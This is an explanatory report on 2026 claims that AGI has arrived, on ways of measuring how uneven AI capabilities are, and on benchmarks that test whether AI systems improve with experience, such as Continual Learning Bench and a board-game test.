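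On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived." In the same post, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. He and Nvidia had previously defined AGI as a system that gets top scores on professional and standardised tests in many fields. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a different definition, an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI", then added, Fortune (2026) reported, that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep that value forever. According to TechSpot, he called the milestone senseless on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August.

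Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold for the September claims. Brockman did post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said the term was less irrelevant to a company that needed to raise money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Nvidia, which sells AI chips, also had a financial interest in the claims.

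Walsh also confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given Astra's trouble with HumanSightBench's counting questions. Chen and colleagues could accept such failures without changing their conclusion, since they don't require a machine to match people at everything.

### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests proposed for general intelligence over the decades. The paper starts from the fact that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, then separates Astra's own results from those of earlier models.

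Astra has direct results on ARC-AGI-3 and many recent tests of mathematics, computer use, software and professional work. Its scores range from near-perfect in mathematics to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A high score on one test doesn't predict a high score on another, which is what one would expect from a jagged system.

For two of the oldest proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the comparison relies on "prior GPT evidence". In March 2025, a separate group in San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Astra could probably do as well, but this isn't certain because companies adjust how each model talks.

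The other is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it originates something that its designers can't account for from its design. This was hard to meet when programmers wrote every rule, but it is much easier for a neural network, whose designers can't fully explain most of what it does. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful."

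Astra has no direct results on some other proposed tests. The Society's survey of past tests includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Robot Student Test, in which it has to earn a degree by taking the same classes as people. The evaluations the survey cites for Astra are all done on a computer, so they can't show whether Astra could control a robot in a stranger's kitchen. People who think general intelligence doesn't need a body would not count this gap against Astra, though the lack of a result on the Robot Student Test should matter more to anyone who wants evidence of learning over several years.

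### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus cited these tasks in his reply to Huang. In short form, an AI must be able to:

1. watch a new film, follow the plot and explain the characters' motives
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
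4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

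In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that Brundage wins their bet if a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of the ten tasks by then. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

The AGI Society describes success at eight tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. It would be, since the tasks are varied and the two men fixed them long before Astra existed. Failure would be much weaker evidence against generality, because hardly any human could pass. Only seven of the tasks don't require prize-winning work, so a system that did all seven would still need a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery to reach eight.

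The consultancy Forrester makes a similar complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It notes that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but answered Huang with tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The tasks are mixed because the bet's terms draw on two earlier essays by Marcus, which proposed standards for AGI and for matching leading humans.

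### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, which dates from the company's early years, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition can give a different result from a test of mental abilities because it weights each task by what someone will pay for it. A model that can't form long-term memories loses a tenth of the marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, but how far it falls short under the charter depends on how much paid work requires such memories, which could be very little or most of it.

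Conversely, a system with full marks for every mental ability but no robot body might not meet the charter's standard, because bricklaying, nursing and plumbing are economically valuable. The charter also requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people, whereas most tests of ability only require it to match them.

Even the word "most" is hard to apply. Suppose an economy has 45 desk workers who earn $90,000 each and 55 manual workers who earn $50,000 each. An AI that outperforms all the desk workers and none of the manual workers covers about 60% of the value, measured by pay, but only 45% of the jobs. If competition from the AI then pushes desk pay down to $50,000, its share of the value also falls to 45%, and it no longer counts as an AGI even though its abilities are the same. Using the wages of a fixed year would solve this problem, but the charter doesn't mention one.

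Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and asked why it should define general intelligence. A measure of paid work may be more useful to an employer or a finance ministry than a measure of intelligence, but it is less useful for settling whether a machine thinks as broadly as a person. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson objects that this leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools.

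### One system or several, and who chooses the standard

Within days of Brockman's briefing, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society argues from this that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. The argument by Chen and colleagues has the same problem. In their conclusion, they compare language models with individual people, but GPT-4.5 passed for human while other models won the olympiad gold medals.

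One reply is that the boundary of an AI system is a matter of convenience. Drexler's collection of services, for example, would be general only as a whole, and OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems". But if a group of models counts as one system, it should be compared with a group of people, such as a company or a university, which is a far higher standard than one educated adult. It also matters whether anyone has connected the models. A user who had only Astra in September couldn't use the internal model that solved Navier–Stokes.

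Marcus also objects to who is setting the standard. He replied to Huang that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", and called it a corporate takeover of a scientific question. AGI now has so many definitions that someone who waits for the results can nearly always find one that fits. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the same objection to Chen and colleagues, saying that they weakened a term that originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations.

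That history is too simple, because the earliest definitions of AGI already differed in how much weight they gave to new problems. Chen and colleagues also start from a common definition. Critics, too, can change a standard after the fact. Musser recalls that the field used to redefine what separated people from machines whenever a program won at chess or Go.

Fixing the terms beforehand helps only if they are complete. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no *single* system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in 2025, but the bet itself refers to "AI systems". If one company's model made a Nobel-level discovery and another's mastered the video games, Brundage could win his bet while Marcus still denied, without contradicting himself, that any one of them was general.

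## How unevenness is measured and whether it is shrinking

Test scores alone don't show how uneven an AI system is. A model that gets 80% on a mathematics test and 60% on a test of reading charts may still be weaker at mathematics, because the mathematics questions may have been easier. To tell whether one ability lags behind another, or whether the gap is closing, researchers have to put the two scores on a common scale. They have tried comparing a model's scores with people's scores, with the difficulty of each question, and with other models' scores, and the results are mixed.

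### An index based on human scores

In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed comparing a model with people on each task. Their method subtracts the average human score from the model's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, which is about the 84th percentile if human scores follow a bell curve. The method cuts off extreme values at a limit, *C*, so that one enormous lead can't dominate the result. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

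z = (x − μ) / σ, cut off at −C and C

J = √( Σ (z − z̄)² / N )

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation, z̄ is the average of the model's z-scores, and N is the number of tasks.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two Google models, two tests and a limit of 3. One test is AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition on which expert human competitors averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The other is ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of grid puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

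| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The index fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics, where it had little room left to improve.

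Morris and colleagues meant this as an illustration and left real estimates to later research. Small changes to the example can alter the result a lot or even reverse the trend.

| Change to the example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Add a task on which both models have a z-score of −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Compare mathematics with ordinary adults | 2.01 | 1.26 |
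| Compare mathematics with ordinary adults, with no limit | 4.58 | 4.18 |

The added task could be counting objects in photographs. If both models were equally bad at it, the newer one would be slightly more uneven, because it is further ahead of people on the other two tasks.

The last two rows assume that ordinary adults would solve an average of 1 AIME question out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would then be more than eight standard deviations ahead of people in mathematics. The limit of 3 hides most of that lead and can also make unevenness appear to shrink. A model at least three standard deviations above people on every task has an index of zero, even if it is much further ahead on some tasks than on others. Once the strongest and weakest abilities have both passed the limit, the index can't show whether the gap between them is still growing, as AI Impacts expected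 it would.

The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so it would count as somewhat uneven despite showing no weakness on either test.

### Rating what each question demands

The jaggedness index needs human scores for every task, and many AI tests don't have them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the questions instead. They wrote 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge, and described what a question at each level from 0 to 5 requires. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

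OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 tests in this way. On a sample of them, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with levels that five people agreed on. Zhou and colleagues then gave all the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that don't make a higher demand on any other scale than on that one.

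Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got 62% of the natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If the test had included 500 copies of each level 5 question, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3 because its success rate at each level would have been the same. This helps explain why studies disagree about whether models can reason. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

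Some questions are hard for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, ten easy sums are harder than one if a single mistake fails the whole set. A separate scale for the time a task takes keeps this added difficulty from being mistaken for a weakness in arithmetic. Another scale rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have seen common questions in training.

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model on the ratings and the model's past results. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictors averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new tests. Microsoft's summary reports about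 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but that number appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on this measure, not the share of predictions that were right.

The profiles are therefore somewhat useful beyond the questions that produced them, though less so on unfamiliar tests. They also show that models can have different strengths. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step were better at logic and at picking out relevant information. But all the questions were text, so the profiles don't cover vision, where many of the failures on simple tasks occur.

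### Profiles for the workplace

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to compare AI systems with the needs of particular jobs. They began with 18 abilities they considered relevant to work. Two AI models rated about 19,500 questions for how much of each ability the question required. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings for them didn't agree, and merged the other 16 into eight because some usually occurred in the same questions.

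They then gave the questions to six systems from Google and OpenAI. A statistical model used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate its level on each of the eight abilities. The levels are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra point means about 2.7 times as much ability.

| Ability | Questions that need it | Average accuracy on them | Average estimated level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge of facts | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
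| Social understanding | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Combining and controlling information | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The systems' average levels across the eight abilities ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7, much less than the range between abilities. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the systems have similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels. The main exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

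The similar shapes may partly come from the method. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the scale for object permanence were stricter, all six systems would look weak at it. Comparing two systems on the same ability avoids this problem. The estimated levels also depend heavily on the statistical model. Accuracy was almost the same on questions that needed factual knowledge as on those that needed instrumental reasoning, partly because most questions needed both. Yet the estimated levels are 5.59 for factual knowledge and 1.22 for instrumental reasoning.

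To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included analysing data and building rapport. For each activity they chose, they picked the five most important abilities and divided 100 points among them. The researchers combined these weights with the systems' profiles to score how well each system suited each activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. Employees gave heavy weight to the same few abilities in nearly every activity, especially planning, language and several kinds of memory, so the ranking hardly changed from one activity to the next.

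The study did not test any of the systems on the work itself, so it provides no evidence of how well the scores predict job performance. Its main check used 20 simulated systems whose abilities the researchers set. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.92 for the shape of the profile and 0.98 for its overall level. But the simulated systems followed the same rules that the statistical model assumes, and real ones may not. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, so a high score means that a system suits an activity better than other systems do, but it may still do the activity poorly.

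### Whether one factor explains the scores

If systems have similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels of ability, a single number might be enough to rank them. Factor analyses of AI test scores seem to support this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. The share is often higher for AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which tests had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

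The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use the index to compare models released years apart, even if the older tests have become too easy for the newer models. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model that ranks high in one field therefore usually ranks high in others.

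This doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Counting objects | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| C | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet every model does much worse on the counting test than on the other, and the best model has the largest gap. This gap doesn't show up in factor analysis, which uses only each model's difference from the average on each test, not the average itself.

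The example shows that models can be jagged even if they have only one to three underlying abilities. The ADeLe Team, who developed the demand scales, argue that these two claims are inconsistent. The team is right, however, that factor analysis misses any ability that all models have or all lack, just as it does with people.

Models do share some weaknesses. HumanSightBench is the picture test on which GPT-6 Astra did so badly at counting. Before adding Astra, Su and colleagues gave eight other models three attempts at each counting question. On 62% of the questions, all eight models failed all three times. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason, such as misjudging whether something would fit. A factor analysis of such tasks could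 largely miss the shared weakness.

The common factor may also reflect how companies build models more than how abilities depend on one another. Companies train on overlapping text, and newer models usually have more data and computing power. Epoch AI notes that tests covering several years show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If a company added more mathematics problems and more translated documents to its training data every year, scores in mathematics and translation would rise together even if neither kind of data helped with the other skill.

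Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two explanations "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves everything. In the contingent case, developers work on each ability separately but improve them all because customers want them all. The largest dimension in Epoch AI's data accounted for about half of the variation. A second, smaller dimension separated models that were good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so Epoch AI treats this dimension as weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

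The general factor may have weakened over time. On four tests, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. This would mean that models had become less alike, not that each had become more uneven. But the later group contained only four models, and as models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences become small and partly random, which by itself weakens correlations.

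### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Factor analysis can miss weaknesses that models share, so researchers also look for them directly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the test-taker sees several coffee mugs and must count the ones in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants that differ in small ways, such as in names or layout.

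Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers. The five best models, which got 96% to 98% right on a single try, averaged 86% by this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%.

The stricter measure magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models do better than this because their errors cluster on particular questions.

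GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case because almost all of its failures came from about 11 questions that it got wrong every time. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Averaged over all 18 models, persistent failures and occasional errors each caused about half of the shortfall.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve at least one question in nearly every group. That conclusion may be too generous. A model that counts the objects correctly in one picture but fails every time on another may lack the ability to handle something in the second, such as overlapping objects.

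Four people answered each original question without tools, and in the final set they were right 90.8% of the time. The best models were more accurate on a single try than the average participant. The participants did not give 16 answers per group, so the 86% can't be compared with a human score. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, but human errors probably cluster too.

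People and models found different things difficult, which is what Morris and colleagues call jaggedness. People were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). Models showed the opposite pattern, with scores ranging from 98% on mathematics to 83% on vision. The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the rankings are comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

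Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Thinking for longer helped much less with vision than with mathematics. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

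### How the choice of questions affects the result

Kelly and colleagues used a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They also tested the variants on models and kept only those that had caused a failure. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the exam therefore can't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in ordinary use. The share of errors due to vision also depends on the mix of questions. More than a third of the groups were in the vision category, and some of the others used pictures.

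In a test made of questions that older models failed, some questions were probably included by chance. A model that randomly gets 5% of its answers wrong has about a 19% chance of making at least one mistake in four tries. Later models would tend to do better on such a question even if they were no more capable. This kind of test is also better at showing which weaknesses have gone than at finding new ones.

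The selection can't explain all the failures, though. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, and they still consistently failed some of the questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, while the other three variants caused few problems.

### Average scores and actual use

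A test's average can also mislead users because their work may involve a different mix of tasks. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models this difference. A system does worse in use than on a test when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. In a simplified form,

extra failures in use = Σ (share of tasks in use − share in the test) × failure rate

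Suppose a model correctly handles 98% of written insurance claims and 80% of damage photographs. On a test with 80% written claims and 20% photographs, it scores 94.4%. An insurer with the opposite mix would get correct results 83.6% of the time. The rate is 10.8 percentage points lower because 60% of the cases have shifted from written claims, where the model fails 2% of the time, to photographs, where it fails 20% of the time. A law firm that handles only written claims would get correct results 98% of the time.

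The average across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains has a similar weakness, but here the right weights come from the organisation's own work. Gans points out that the difference is predictable, so an organisation can examine its mix of tasks before adopting a system. It can then pay to improve weak performance on the tasks that matter to it, or have people check the results on those tasks. Gans also wants AI companies to report results by task type so customers can recalculate the average.

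This works only if the categories are narrow enough. "Vision" would be too broad for a warehouse that wanted to count boxes, because GPT-6 Astra is much better at spotting fine visual differences than at counting. A workplace may also need its own measurements if its photographs are darker or more cluttered than those in any public test.

### Whether the gaps are closing

The best evidence of a recent trend comes from comparing versions of the same model on *Humanity's First Exam*. This table gives the share of groups in which all 16 answers would be right:

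| Category | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 70.8% | 83.3% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | 73.9% | 90.2% |
| Highest minus lowest | 51.0 points | 20.9 points | 18.6 points | 9.4 points |

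In both pairs, the two weakest categories improved most in percentage points. The gap between the strongest and weakest categories fell by more than half for Claude Fable and by about half for GPT-6 Astra. It fell less for Google's smaller models, from about 40 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash to 35 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because each category has few groups. GPT-6.2 Astra's vision score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Strong categories had less room to improve, so some narrowing was almost inevitable once they approached 100%.

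Comparing failure rates as ratios can reverse the trend. GPT-6 Astra failed 7.5% of the mathematics groups and 26.1% of the vision groups, a rate about 3.5 times as high. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.7% and 9.8%, a ratio of almost six. The vision failure rate fell by more percentage points, but the mathematics rate fell by a larger proportion. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many mistakes to expect, while the ratio shows how much more checking the vision tasks need.

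Other measurements show that a better overall score doesn't mean every ability has improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the other systems in planning, one of their weaker abilities, but object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among its own weakest. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max was better at perceiving colour.

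These results are good evidence that the best models now fail less often at simple tasks, including the visual ones that were hardest for them. They are much weaker evidence that abilities overall are becoming more even, because easy tests can't measure how far the strongest abilities have risen. A model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can't score above 100% on elementary mathematics. To measure the gap between the strongest and weakest abilities, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same broad set of tasks, with human scores for each task and questions hard enough that the best models still make mistakes.

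## Whether current systems improve with experience

Tests of easy questions, such as the one by Kelly and colleagues, give a model each question separately, so they can't show whether it improves with practice. To find out, researchers have to give a system a series of related problems and check whether the earlier ones help with the later ones. Several groups built such tests in 2026 and found that AI systems often improve with experience, but usually by much less than they could, and that a system's memory sometimes makes it perform worse.

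### What a fair test needs

A rising score isn't enough to show learning. If an assistant correctly answers 60% of questions about a company's database in its first week and 80% in its fourth, the questions may have become easier. A consistently high score isn't evidence of learning either, because the assistant may have been able to answer the questions from the start.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions that help rule out these explanations. The problems in a series must share some hidden structure that a system can discover, such as the odd way a company stores its prices. That structure must be specific to the test, so that no model knows it from training. Systems must start well below the maximum score, and each attempt must yield information, such as an error message, that helps with later ones.

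The most important part of the design is a control, in which the researchers run the same system on the same problems with and without its memory of earlier problems. An unusually easy problem is easy in both runs, so the difference between them shows what experience contributed. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends the same comparison and argues that many tests of AI memory check only whether a system can recall facts from its past. A system could pass such a test and still repeat the mistakes it remembers.

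### Six tasks and a measure of gain

Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, has six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 problems. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The score for a correct answer is the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. After question 20 the researchers change the database, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

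Asawa and colleagues call the difference between the two runs the gain. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divide it by the largest gain the system could have made:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.053 points out of 40 on the database task with memory and 8.200 without. Each question was worth up to one point. With memory, it gained 13.853 of the 31.8 points it had missed without memory, a normalized gain of 43.6%. If it had answered every question correctly in both runs, these scores would correspond to about 7 queries per question with memory and 12 without.

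The best system over all six tasks was the same model with the full record of earlier problems in its context. It averaged 25.4%, but its gains varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | Normalized gain |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Forecasting a furniture chain's sales | 12 | How demand depends on product, place and price | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Column names, units and quirks | 25% |
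| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels have transmitters that are temporarily silent | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | How the variables in five studies relate to one another | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the average gain. There, the system receives one store's figures for one year at a time, so a system that keeps the old figures has more data to forecast from. Remembering facts also helps a lot in radio monitoring. The gains are smallest for poker and the disease studies, where a system has to interpret its experience, for example by working out that an opponent never folds. This suggests that the model was better at reusing facts than at drawing general lessons from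 them, although six tasks are too few to establish this.

The gains for individual tasks are also uncertain. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs with memory for nearly every system but ran each system only once without it. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4's score without memory ranged from about 8.1 to 10.0, depending on which memory system the researchers had switched off. Only two of the gains on that task were larger than this spread.

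### Plain context and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the full record in context generally worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full record produced a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model updated at each step and 8.6% for ACE, which updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. ACE also cost more than three times as much as keeping the full record.

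One dedicated system, Mem0, is an exception. It automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. With GPT-5.4, it matched plain context's gain of 20.2%, although its score with memory was lower. Its gains were larger than plain context's on the database and bug-fixing tasks but much smaller on radio monitoring, perhaps partly because the full list has 13 channels and Mem0 retrieves only ten memories at a time.

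The tasks also favour plain context because they are short enough for a model to keep most or all of the record. Over months of work, a good method of choosing what to keep would matter more.

Sorting an agent's memories by type of task may help it learn from experience. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs code and saves instructions it has tested. When all tasks shared one memory, lessons from one kind of repair interfered with others. Over 27 series of tasks, using only instructions from the same kind of task raised average performance by 0.063 compared with the shared memory and by 0.055 compared with a memory that was never updated. The agent therefore performed slightly worse with the shared memory than with one that was never updated.

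### How systems misuse their experience

In the recorded runs, systems overreacted to recent results and ignored older ones. In the sales task, one agent concluded it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. Its overall score barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 beds to 580. A person with the same history might have averaged the evidence from several years.

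In the disease task, another agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The latest study lacked the data that defined 28 of those groups, but the agent had seen relevant data in earlier studies. It dismissed the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave the same estimate for all 28. It earned 0.005 points, compared with an average maximum of 0.162. The agent's notes contained relevant information, but it failed to use it.

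In the database task, systems often kept early, incorrect assumptions even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory can also make performance worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it treated each hand as new, but only 115 with its notepad.

Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after conditions changed from the gain on the problems that followed. The first-problem gain shows whether old lessons carry over to new conditions, and it was close to zero for ACE and for GPT-5.4 with plain context. But their formula weights each gain by its number of problems, and only five of the 120 poker hands come first in a stage, so on some tasks the first-problem gain would be small even for a system that applied old lessons perfectly.

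### Practice at a board game

Continual Learning Bench has no human scores, so it can't show whether a gain of 25% is poor by human standards. A test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers includes human players. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game used for the test. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play it once. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it.

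Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the original experiment, in which models played the game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last 20% of games counted. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an expert who had completed 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

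The models had trouble with the game's main danger, fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and can play for about 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points a round and lasted fewer than eight. The models also experimented too little. The game has 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest may allow twice as many objectives as the weakest, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

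With a strategy guide written by an experienced player, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They failed to make full use of good advice, so poor notes were only part of the problem. Epoch AI later wrote a guide with more specific steps, which helped more.

In the current version of the test, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays eight practice games and two scored ones, and its result is the better of the two scores. As a control, the same model plays only two games and tries to score as high as possible in both. Epoch AI subtracts the control result from the ten-game result to get a learning score. In July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

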